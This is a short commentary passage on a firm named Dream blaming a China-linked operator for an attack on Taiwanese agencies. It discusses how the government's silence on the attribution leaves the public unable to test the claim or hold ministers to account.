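The public loses an official test of Dream's claim. Dream will not share its data, and Taiwan's investigators, who could compare Dream's findings with the affected agencies' records, have not said whether they agree. They might stay silent whether they believed Dream was right, were unsure, or had found that the operator had no link to China. In the last case, the public would go on suspecting China, and the investigators would be under no pressure to correct the mistake.

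People also can't hold the government to account for a claim it hasn't made. Legislators can't ask the minister to justify blaming China for this attack, because the minister hasn't done so, and Chinese officials have no government finding to rebut. The ministry could partly address this without naming a country. It could list which of Dream's findings it has checked and which it disputes, or say whether it has reached any view about the operator. If the evidence is too sensitive to publish, legislators could examine it in private and report only whether they found it convincing.
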